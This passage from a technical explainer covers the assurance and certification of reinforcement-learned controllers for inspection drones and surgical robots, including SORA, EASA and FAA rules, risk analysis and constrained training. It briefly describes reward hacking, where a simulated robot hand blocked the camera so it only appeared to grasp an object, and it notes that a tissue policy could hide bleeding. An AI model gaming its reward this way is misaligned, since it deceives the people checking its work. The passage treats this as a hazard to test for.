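| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The result is SAIL IV, which corresponds to losing control no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours. With only one of the two mitigations, the ground class would be 5, but the SAIL would still be IV. To reach SAIL III, the operator would have to lower the air risk as well. It could keep the drones close to the wires, where few aircraft fly, and argue for ARC-b. Helicopters also inspect power lines, so the operator would need to know the grid company's schedule.

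The SAIL determines how strong the evidence must be for each of SORA's safety objectives, which cover the operator, the crew and the drone. At low robustness, the operator can often declare that it meets an objective. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness generally requires a third party to check it. For system safety, SAIL IV requires medium robustness, which includes a strategy for detecting and managing failures that could lead to a hazard. A drone for SAIL IV normally needs a design verification report from EASA, and one for SAIL V or VI needs a type certificate.

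High robustness for system safety, which starts at SAIL V, also requires developers to follow a recognised standard for software whose errors could contribute to the worst failures. No such standard exists for reinforcement-learned policies, so in practice a policy whose errors could contribute to those failures is limited to SAIL IV. Even below SAIL V, SORA can require a recognised development standard for software that keeps the drone inside its planned area if a stray drone could reach much more crowded ground. The sensible design is to use a simple conventional device that cuts the motors to keep the drone inside that area, instead of relying on the learned policy.

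SORA also sets no target for avoiding collisions between the two drones. Its air risk classes concern collisions with crewed aircraft. Because the drones fly out of sight in ARC-c, they need a way to avoid crewed aircraft that leaves no more than about a third of the collisions that would otherwise happen. A collision between the two drones enters the assessment only as a loss of control over people on the ground. Preventing that collision is the learned policy's main task, so the company has to propose a target for it.

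### EASA's proposed rules for AI

Unlike surgical robots, drones are not directly subject to the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take those duties into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's first step was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and should maintain the current level of safety.

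EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person, for example with analysis or advice.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with limited or no real-time human intervention.

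The levels above 0 have sublevels. In the top two, people can override the system's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. This description comes from Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal.

The inspection drones are hard to classify as Level 2 or Level 3A, because the policy acts by itself and the pilot can override it. The time available might settle the matter. If the drones detect each other at 300 metres, the pilot has 10 seconds before they meet to notice the problem, understand it and choose a manoeuvre for one or both. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough and recommends asking whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations. The company has an incentive to claim Level 2, because the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2.

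EASA's main addition to conventional software assurance is learning assurance: planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues set out the duties in the concept papers that preceded the proposal. Several of them are awkward for reinforcement learning:

- **Data:** developers must show that the training, validation and test data suit the operating domain, which is hard when the data change with the policy.
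- **Generalisation:** developers must put a numerical bound on how much performance could drop on new inputs. The usual bounds assume that the new inputs come from the same source as the test data. A drone that turns slightly too late puts itself, and the other drone, in positions that the test data may not contain.
- **Training environment:** developers must qualify the training tools if they want to use the training process as evidence. For the inspection company, those tools include the simulator.
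- **Explanation and recording:** engineers and users need suitable explanations of the outputs, and the system must record data for monitoring and accident investigation.
- **Deployment:** developers must show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour. This duty suits a frozen policy well, because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

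Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not relax its requirements merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. If the company hopes that a conventional monitor around the policy will lower the policy's assurance level, it should settle that with EASA before designing the monitor.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and rules out continuous learning in operation. Developers can update a model offline through a controlled change process. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants human operators to keep sole authority over decisions. That requirement would exclude the inspection company's policy, which is meant to act before a pilot can.

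NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where the model finds patterns without labels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. EASA has started the technical work and on 3 June 2026 published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which it describes as adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

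A concept paper is guidance, so it has less force than a rule. In Issue 02 (2024), EASA says the paper's objectives can be used to prepare approvals until formal rules exist, but are not definitive. According to its AI roadmap, EASA has already applied earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The inspection company could ask for the same treatment under Issue 03, but it would be relying on a text that EASA may still change.

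EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it had not appeared by 10 September, and EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. Until EASA finishes both proposals, an authority assessing a drone under SORA has no binding AI specification to apply.

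Mitchell told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. Those dates are a limited guide for drone developers because they come from a flight school, not the agency, and the specific category already lets small drones fly with a good deal of automation.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Rules of this kind usually leave the engineering detail to a standard. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing one for machine learning, which will be called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. If the FAA and EASA both accept it, developers could use one process in the US and Europe, as they do with DO-178C.

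SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the scope of the committee's draft. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic management. Its first issue accepts only supervised learning that has finished before deployment, and only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it if their hazard assessment gives a higher level. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

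The draft divides development into two connected parts. In the first, engineers write requirements for the learned component, manage its data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they implement the model as ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards and check that it still behaves like the trained version. The inspection company could follow most of the second part today, because a frozen policy is like any other trained network. The first part is harder to adapt because much of it concerns datasets.

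The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft in late October. Even if the committee meets its year-end target, the inspection company will have to wait for the later work on reinforcement learning.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is mainly concerned that the draft will arrive too late for the agency's rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft concentrates on the development process, while the FAA wants evidence about the finished model. For reinforcement learning, the FAA's emphasis looks more useful, since a careful training process can still produce a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator. But tests alone have to cover a huge range of situations, and a disciplined process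 can reveal which ones the developer left out.

### Part 107 and its waivers

In the United States, most commercial flights with drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) fall under Part 107 of the FAA's regulations. The pilot needs a remote pilot certificate, keeps the drone in sight, generally stays below 400 feet and flies one drone at a time. The drone doesn't need an airworthiness certificate. Part 107 doesn't prohibit learned controllers, but the pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it follows the rules.

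The inspection flight breaks at least two of these limits, because the drones fly out of sight and one pilot is in charge of both. The company can apply for a waiver, which lets it depart from specified rules if it shows that it can fly safely under the waiver's conditions. The application would describe the route, the traffic, the drones, the crew and what happens when something fails. The FAA might then limit the flights to certain places or require observers on the ground.

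Waivers let a developer legally collect flight experience early, but they are less useful for establishing that a policy is safe. The FAA judges the operation as a whole, so a company may get a waiver because observers watch the sky and the drone flies over empty land. That waiver is little evidence of how the policy would perform elsewhere. A company also cannot use a Part 107 waiver to deliver other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. Delivery companies have instead used air carrier certificates together with exemptions from other rules.

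### The proposed Part 108

The FAA wants to replace many of these individual permissions with Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal, published on 7 August 2025, covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying at or below 400 feet. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to allow routine flights for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

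Under the proposal, a drone would need an airworthiness acceptance instead of the traditional type certificate. Industry bodies would write consensus standards, and the FAA would decide which ones to accept as means of compliance. The manufacturer would then test its design and declare that it meets the accepted standards. This is quicker than certification, but it depends on having a suitable standard. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the most promising candidate is ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, though it covers the bounds around a complex function more than the function itself.

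The proposal would also move responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating company. The company would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and step in when needed. This arrangement suits learned control better than Part 107 does, because it does not treat a human pilot as steering the drone.

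Fleet size affects which approval the company needs. Under a permit, the lighter of the two approvals, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones and a surveying company up to 25. A larger or riskier operation would need a certificate, which involves more FAA oversight and requires a formal safety management system. Operators would also use approved data services to keep planned flights from conflicting. For the inspection company's two drones, such a service could separate the routes before take-off, leaving the learned policy to handle delays, gusts and other departures from the plan. Every drone with the same policy would share its weaknesses, but the caps limit how many drones under one permit a single fault could affect.

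Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the final rule. On 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the text had been under White House review since 10 July.

The proposal's disputed right-of-way rules directly affect how a developer trains a policy. Crewed aircraft normally have the right of way over drones, but the proposal would require those that don't broadcast their position to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on these rules in January 2026. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance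 between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

A trained policy has no separate right-of-way rule that an engineer could edit, so if the FAA changes who must yield, the company may have to change the reward, retrain and repeat its tests. It would be safer to train the policy to avoid every aircraft it can detect, whatever the final rule requires, and accept some needless detours.

### The FAA's roadmap for AI

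The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, so it creates no duties for applicants. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA intends to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, keep responsibility with designers and developers, and start with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also sees drones and other lower-risk aircraft as a way to gain experience.

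Where existing rules don't fit a certified system, the FAA can agree on a method with the applicant in an issue paper, which records the problem and the accepted means of compliance. For its altitude adviser, Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network, its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results.

The FAA has also described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. Some transfer easily to the inspection drones. Sensitivity, for example, is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. To test it, engineers could shift the other drone's measured position by half a metre and check that the policy doesn't reverse the turn. Expected error and level of confidence are statistical measures. Behaviour includes what the model does both inside and outside its operating domain.

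Precision and data completeness are harder to meet. The FAA defines precision as how closely the output matches the expected output in the data. For an altitude adviser, a conventional algorithm can calculate the correct answer to compare with. But when two drones converge, turning left and climbing may both be safe, and whether a turn is good depends on what the other drone does next. The company could instead use a measure of the whole encounter, such as the smallest distance between the drones, but the FAA would have to agree. Data completeness means that the data cover all valid inputs. The company would have to show this for the combinations of position, speed, wind and sensor error that its simulator generates.

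### What an applicant can do now

A company can start flying under existing rules if it gives the policy little authority. In Europe, it can test in the open category with a pilot watching, then apply for authorisation to fly over thinly populated land in the specific category. In the United States, it can begin under Part 107 and ask for waivers once it has results. The FAA doesn't require a SORA assessment, but doing one is still useful because the company has to estimate how many people are below and how much air traffic is nearby.

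Starting on a less populated route would also lower the level of evidence required. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the same drone has an intrinsic ground risk class of 4. The air risk usually starts at ARC-b, so the SAIL is III without mitigations, or II if a parachute lowers the ground risk class to 3. At SAIL II, SORA requires no separate evidence on the drone's system safety, so the company can collect flight data without first having to justify its neural network.

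The company should prepare for the later, harder approval from the beginning by freezing each version of the policy and recording the reward, simulator settings and training runs that produced it. It should also write down what the system should not do, since EASA recommends that authorities ask applicants about this. Proposed Issue 03 is the best indication of what EASA will expect from reinforcement learning, and the FAA's six characteristics are a similar guide for the United States.

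The company cannot yet claim compliance with ED-324 or rely on Part 108. It is also unlikely to get a learned policy accepted where the policy's failure alone could bring down a crewed aircraft. To avoid crewed aircraft, it would do better to use a conventional collision avoidance system that can overrule the policy. The policy could then handle encounters between the company's own drones, where a mistake would usually destroy two drones and endanger the people below.

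## From hazards to measurable safety requirements

The rules for surgical robots and drones leave companies to set the most important numerical limits. No regulation specifies how close a robotic arm controlled by a learned policy may come to an artery, or how far apart two drones must be when they start to brake. Engineers set these limits by describing where the policy will operate, listing what could go wrong there, rating each danger and choosing a value that testers can measure.

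### The operating domain and the list of hazards

The company starts with the operating domain, because its engineers will look for hazards only inside it. For the tissue arm, the domain might be adults having their first abdominal operation, with a fold of fat in the gripper and the artery in view of the camera. Scar tissue from earlier surgery would be outside it. For the inspection drones, the domain might be daylight, wind below 8 metres per second and two drones that both broadcast their position. Someone has to be able to check each condition before or during use. "Patients with normal tissue" is not a suitable condition, because nobody can measure beforehand how far the tissue stretches.

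Next, the team lists the harms and how they could happen. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The moving gripper is a hazard, a gripper 2 millimetres from the artery is a hazardous situation, and a torn artery is the harm. Many engineers outside medicine call the hazardous situation the hazard.

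The list also has to cover foreseeable misuse, such as a surgeon starting the arm on scar tissue or leaving it pulling for an hour. Agler adds loss of situational awareness, a hazard that grows with autonomy. A surgeon who hasn't touched the third arm for ten minutes may not know how hard it is pulling.

Engineers can lose part of a good hazard analysis when they turn it into requirements. For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each intended behaviour were excessive, insufficient or late. They found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the cargo at substantial risk. But their requirement is only that the vehicle will not be "in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". Under a literal reading, a vehicle could spend 15 steps in each of three zones, 45 in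 total, and still pass. The limit also leaves no margin below the level at which the risk becomes substantial.

Imrie and colleagues included the collision limit of 0.1 because staff face some risk when they recover a damaged vehicle, but they give no calculation linking one collision in ten missions to an acceptable number of injured staff.

### What has gone wrong with surgical robots

Accident records help engineers complete the list of hazards. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from the FDA's public database of suspected device problems. The reports date from 2000 to 2013 and include 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period.

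Most of the reports concern equipment that broke or stopped working. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of them, and 10.5% involved electrical sparking or damaged instrument covers. System errors and video problems made up only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 59% of the cases where the surgeon had to switch to a non-robotic technique.

The category closest to a control failure is unintended operation, with 1,078 reports, 52 injuries and two deaths. Those reports make up 10.1% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives 8.6%. The category combines movements that the surgeon didn't command with instruments that didn't respond or that the system didn't recognise, so engineers can't use it to estimate how often a robot moves wrongly.

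Alemzadeh and colleagues also read 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012. Of these, 62% involved device malfunctions and 7.1% involved mistakes by the surgical team. The second figure is probably too low, because people are less likely to report an event to a device database if the device worked. Many accidents had several causes. In one chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team couldn't clear. The team had too little training in troubleshooting, and the surgeon decided to move the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, and the patient was injured.

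Estimates of how often surgical robots fail depend heavily on what researchers count. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) draws on later years of the same FDA database. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pools 25 published studies covering 3.3 million procedures. *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025) summarises a talk in which Paciotti used the manufacturer's records of 1.8 million procedures.

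| Source | What the researchers counted | Share of procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Malfunctions reported to the FDA, 2000–2013 | 0.46% |
| Hsieh and Huang | All da Vinci reports to the FDA, January 2015 to June 2025 | 0.42% |
| Paciotti and colleagues | Malfunctions in published studies | 1.0% |
| Pham | Procedures with at least one system alert, 2022 | 2.45% |

Injury figures vary for the same reason. Hsieh and Huang found 55 reported injuries per 100,000 procedures, whereas Paciotti and colleagues found about 10 injuries caused by malfunctions per 100,000. A company also can't assume that a new robot will match the record of an older one. In Hsieh and Huang's data, the rate of reported injuries was about 30 times higher for the da Vinci SP than for the X and Xi models. The difference may come from the machine, the kinds of operation or the way people report problems,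 but the database can't show which.

Robots that help surgeons cut bone provide better evidence for a distance limit, because the surgeon can compare the planned cut with the actual one. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, reviewed 140 reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement. Stryker's MAKO arm has a boundary meant to stop the surgeon cutting beyond the plan. The cut still went too far in nine of the 45 MAKO reports. In one example, it did so by 1.5 to 3 millimetres with the boundary switched on. With Zimmer Biomet's ROSA, a cut planned at 9.5 millimetres measured 13 millimetres. In eight of 15 reports on an older navigation system, the screen showed a result that differed from the real one, without an error message.

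In another 11 reports, the software in a Smith & Nephew system did not warn that a planned cut might notch the thigh bone. The people who filed the reports put this one fault into four categories, so an engineer who only counted categories would have missed it. The mix of failures also varies between studies. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that 304 of 546 events in US reports on robotic hip replacement were hardware failures. Rowe and Rowe did not see this pattern in Australia.

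These studies contain almost nothing about learned control because few robots use it. Reports on other learned software are starting to appear. A Johnson & Johnson unit added machine learning to a navigation system for sinus treatment in 2021, and Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a rising number of injury claims involving medical devices with AI. A claim doesn't establish that the software caused the injury, but a company can use it to add a possible hazard to its list.

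### Rating risks under ISO 14971

For each hazardous situation, the team estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The likelihood is easier to estimate in two parts, as van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the gripper comes too close to the artery in one procedure out of 1,000, and one such approach in 50 injures the artery. The probability of injury is then P1 × P2, or one in 50,000 procedures. The team compares this figure and the severity of the injury with criteria that the company set in advance. The team must also rate milder harms separately, because a small tear in the fat may be common enough to pose a larger risk.

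If a risk is too high, the team looks first for a safer design, then for protective measures, and relies on warnings and training only after that. For the arm, a gripper too weak to tear an artery would be better than an alarm. Finally, the team considers the remaining risks together, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

ISO 14971 works for a learned controller as long as the team analyzes the whole device. They can ask what happens if the gripper pulls too hard without knowing how the neural network works. It is harder to estimate P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. An engineer can look up how often a motor fails, but a policy can steer the gripper towards an artery even when no part has failed, and only trials can show how often it does.

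ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide published in June 2026, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device before developing it, so that test results can't influence the criteria, and to keep training and test data separate. New random layouts from the training simulator would meet the wording of this second condition but not its purpose.

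NSF, a testing and certification organisation, writes in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) that the guide's most useful part is its table of example hazards. NSF adds that the guide rarely explains how to measure those hazards and assumes that a model's answers can be checked against known correct ones. The tissue policy has no single correct answer, because several different pulls on a fold of tissue may all be acceptable.

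### Aviation safety assessment

The main guideline for safety assessment in aviation is SAE's ARP4761A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-135. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working, worked incorrectly or failed without anyone noticing. The worst effect determines how often the failure may occur. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They use the tree to divide the permitted failure rate among the parts, and later check whether the finished design stays within those limits.

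The company can use ARP4761A's method to set its missing target for collisions between the inspection drones, although SORA doesn't require it. SAIL IV allows one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. Suppose the company reserves a tenth of that for these collisions, or one per 100,000 flight hours for each drone. If each drone meets the other twice per flight hour, no more than one encounter in 200,000 may end in a collision. With an independent braking device that fails in one encounter out of 100, the policy may fail in one out of 2,000. These figures are illustrative, but the company could realistically test a requirement like the last one.

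The calculation is valid only if the policy and the braking device fail independently. If both use the same position signal, an error in that signal makes both fail. ARP4761A therefore includes a common mode analysis, in which engineers look for single causes that could disable supposedly separate protections. This analysis is especially useful for a learned controller because its backup often uses the same sensors.

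Fault trees are less useful inside the policy. Engineers can break "the brakes fail" down into a dead motor or a broken wire, but they can't break down "the policy turns the wrong way", because no component is faulty and the frozen policy is doing what its training produced. Bragg and Habli make a similar objection to fault trees and to failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each component can fail. Both methods come from an approach that explains accidents by identifiable component failures.

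### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer and one of Alemzadeh's co-authors. It treats safety as a control problem. A team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. Next, it asks when each command would be unsafe. Finally, it looks for reasons the controller might send an unsafe command.

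STPA has four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Tissue-holding arm | Inspection drone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Doesn't loosen its pull after a cut weakens the fold | Doesn't brake as the other drone approaches |
| Given when harmful | Pulls while the gripper holds part of the artery wall | Turns into the other drone's path |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Loosens the tissue while the surgeon is cutting | Brakes too late to stop |
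| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps up the tension until the tissue loses its blood supply | Resumes its route before the other drone has passed |

Each of these can happen while all the parts work normally, so STPA suits a learned policy better than a list of component failures does. The team also treats the surgeon and the pilot as controllers and examines what they can see and how quickly they can respond. Fiazza and Fiorini support this wider view in *Design for Interpretability*, arguing that patient safety depends on the whole system, while existing standards concentrate on physical contact between robot and patient. They would also restrict neural networks to parts that people can interpret, which would probably rule out the tissue policy.

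STPA produces no probabilities, so the team still needs ISO 14971 or the aviation method to decide which rows matter most. The last step is also harder with a neural network because there is no braking rule to inspect when a drone brakes late. The engineer has to look for what the reward left out and which situations the simulator never produced.

### Causes that come from reinforcement learning

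A reward can omit a harm, as the reward for Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle omits the energy limit. They marked the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the vehicle's goal, so that the engineers designing the reward would pay attention to them, but they saw no such conflict for the energy limit. About four in ten trials failed but fewer than one in ten ended in a collision, so roughly three in ten ended with neither a collision nor a delivery. The missing energy term may be only part of the reason, but comparing the reward with the hazard list line by line would have revealed the omission.

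Bragg and Habli warn that overly protective penalties for harm can remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while penalties that are too lenient increase the risk. For example, a tissue policy with a huge penalty for approaching the artery might hold the fold so loosely that the surgeon can't see where to cut. The size of each penalty is therefore a safety decision, and the people who analyse the hazards should review it.

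A policy can also earn its reward in an unintended way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A tissue policy that loses points for visible blood could similarly learn to cover a bleeding vessel with the fold. To catch this in simulation, testers need a measurement that the reward doesn't use, such as the simulator's record of blood loss.

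Some states never come up in training. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, largely by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing that group. Despite millions of practice games, KataGo couldn't handle a position that a good human player could. Similarly, a drone policy trained only with moving traffic might misjudge a drone that hovers, and a tissue-handling policy's training might never have included a patient who coughs under light anaesthesia. Policies that react to each other can also produce unfamiliar states, even when each one is safe on its own.

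Harm can also build up over a sequence of actions that are each acceptable. The documented example is the vehicle's time in unsafe zones, where every step counts equally toward the limit and the 21st exceeds it. A tissue policy could tighten its grip by a tenth of a millimetre 100 times and stretch the fold by a centimetre, and checks on single movements would not detect this. The company needs limits on the total stretch and on the time under tension.

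### Distance limits for the arm and the drones

The figures in both calculations are illustrative. A real company would have to measure them.

The arm's tool moves at up to 20 millimetres per second and stops 0.1 seconds after the system detects a problem. The system's estimate of the distance between tool and artery can be wrong by up to 1.5 millimetres. The boundary around the artery is therefore

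20 mm/s × 0.1 s + 1.5 mm = 3.5 mm

If the system orders a stop when the measured distance is 3.5 millimetres, the tool should come to rest before it touches the artery. The calculation is cautious because it uses full speed for the whole 0.1 seconds, but it also treats the artery as still, which is optimistic. If breathing moves the artery towards the tool at 5 millimetres per second, the boundary must increase to 4 millimetres.

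The position error deserves the most scrutiny. It has to be the worst case within the operating domain, since an average would be too small about half the time. The ROSA cut that Rowe and Rowe describe was 3.5 millimetres deeper than planned, and an error of that size would use up the entire boundary. The company also needs a force limit in addition to the distance limit, because the arm can tear an artery from 10 millimetres away by pulling on the tissue attached to it.

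For the drones, suppose the company slows them from 15 to 8 metres per second on the stretch where they pass. They approach head-on, take 0.2 seconds to react, brake at 4 metres per second squared and must stay 2 metres apart. Each drone covers 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 metres before it starts to slow down, and then 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 metres while braking. The drones must therefore react when the gap between them is

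2 × (1.6 m + 8 m) + 2 m = 21.2 m

At the original 15 metres per second, the required distance would be about 64 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing down before the drones meet is therefore a simple way to reduce it.

The 21.2 metres is the gap between the nearest edges of the drones. If they broadcast the positions of their centres, the company has to add 1.5 metres for their width. An error of one metre in each position adds another two metres, for a total of 24.7. The formula also assumes that both drones brake. If one keeps flying straight ahead, it will eventually reach the drone that has stopped, however large the gap. The company therefore also has to require that each drone can move out of the way by itself.

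These limits hold only if something enforces them when the policy doesn't, and only while the figures used to calculate them remain accurate. If a software update lengthens the drones' reaction time from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, they have to start reacting 4.8 metres earlier. The company should therefore set requirements for these figures too, for instance that each drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared with a full payload and a tailwind.

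## Limiting what the policy may do

Developers can enforce the 3.5-millimetre boundary around the artery and the 21.2-metre gap between the drones in two ways. They can penalize the policy for violations during training, so that it learns to avoid them. They can also surround the finished policy with separate components that block or replace its actions. The penalties make dangerous actions rarer. Developers can sometimes prove mathematically that the separate components enforce the limits, but the proof depends on assumptions about sensors, motors and tissue.

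### Training with a budget for violations

The delivery vehicle's engineers set a price of 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and left the limit of 20 steps out of the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the problem itself. The simulator returns a cost alongside the reward, for instance 1 for every step in an unsafe zone, and the developer looks for the policy π that solves

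maximise J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward per episode, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. For the vehicle, d would be 20.

Most training algorithms cannot handle a side condition directly. The Lagrangian method turns the problem into a single quantity that they can maximise:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a price that the algorithm learns. Training repeats these steps:

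1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Change the price: new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d), where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

Suppose the penalty per unsafe step is 0.1, the learning rate η is 0.005, and the vehicle averages 30 steps in unsafe zones against a limit of 20. The penalty rises by 0.005 × 10 to 0.15, so the next round of training more strongly favors routes around the zones. If the average later falls to 16, which is below the limit, the penalty falls too.

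The penalty weight on safety violations tends to overshoot during training. It keeps rising while violations exceed the allowed limit, so by the time the policy complies, the weight is too high and the policy is overcautious. The weight then falls and the violations return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this as a feedback control problem and reduces the swings with a better controller for the weight, though only in simulation. The swings matter for assurance because the developer has to freeze the policy at some point, and two versions saved an hour apart may have quite different violation rates.

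The multiplier can also grow without settling when the budget is near zero, as it should be for torn arteries. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) uses a different constrained method for this reason. In its simulated task, a person and a robot jointly push an instrument around a rigid obstacle. The constrained policy never hit the obstacle, even when the obstacle had a shape not used in training, but it moved more cautiously. A policy trained with ordinary penalties generally earned the highest reward. The task ends before the instrument touches tissue, and only two people tried the policies with a real hand controller, so the results provide little evidence about retraction.

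*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simulated drone that had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. A policy trained with penalties traded safety for reward, even though the penalties also covered obstacles the drone would reach within half a second. A constrained policy kept violations low while earning a comparable reward.

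### Why an average budget is not a guarantee

If the company that makes the tissue arm sets d at 0.01 violations per operation, a policy that pulls too hard once in every hundred operations meets the budget, and so does one that pulls too hard ten times in one operation out of a thousand. If hospitals use the arm in 5,000 operations a year, the first policy pulls too hard on 50 patients a year.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, where one episode in ten has a cost of 100. The policy still complies if the other nine average less than about 17. According to the same paper, the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within budget when the policy is a neural network, because the method searches for a good policy and may not find one.

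A chance constraint is closer to what a surgeon would want. It limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, for example to one operation in 100,000. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that such constraints are harder to handle because they depend on rare episodes rather than on an average. The calculated probability also depends on how often each event occurs in the simulator. If the simulated artery never moves, the probability excludes injuries caused by arterial movement.

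*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a learned penalty with an override. Its policies choose how long to wait before the next control update, and a separate check predicts when the wait would be unsafe. With a Lagrangian penalty and a budget of 0.01, the violation rate was 7.95% for a simulated pendulum and 35.40% for a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor's rate had climbed to 59.35% by the end of training. When the check could override the policy, the rate was zero. It was zero by definition, because the override removes exactly the events that the check predicts, and it doesn't account for dangers that the check misses. But a company can examine a check much more easily than a policy.

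### Fixed bounds, masks and shields

The simplest operating limits are fixed. Software or hardware caps the arm's speed at 20 millimetres per second, a clutch slips above a maximum pull, and the controller blocks any command that would move the tool outside a box around the fold. These limits need no prediction and almost no knowledge of the tissue, so engineers can test them in an afternoon.

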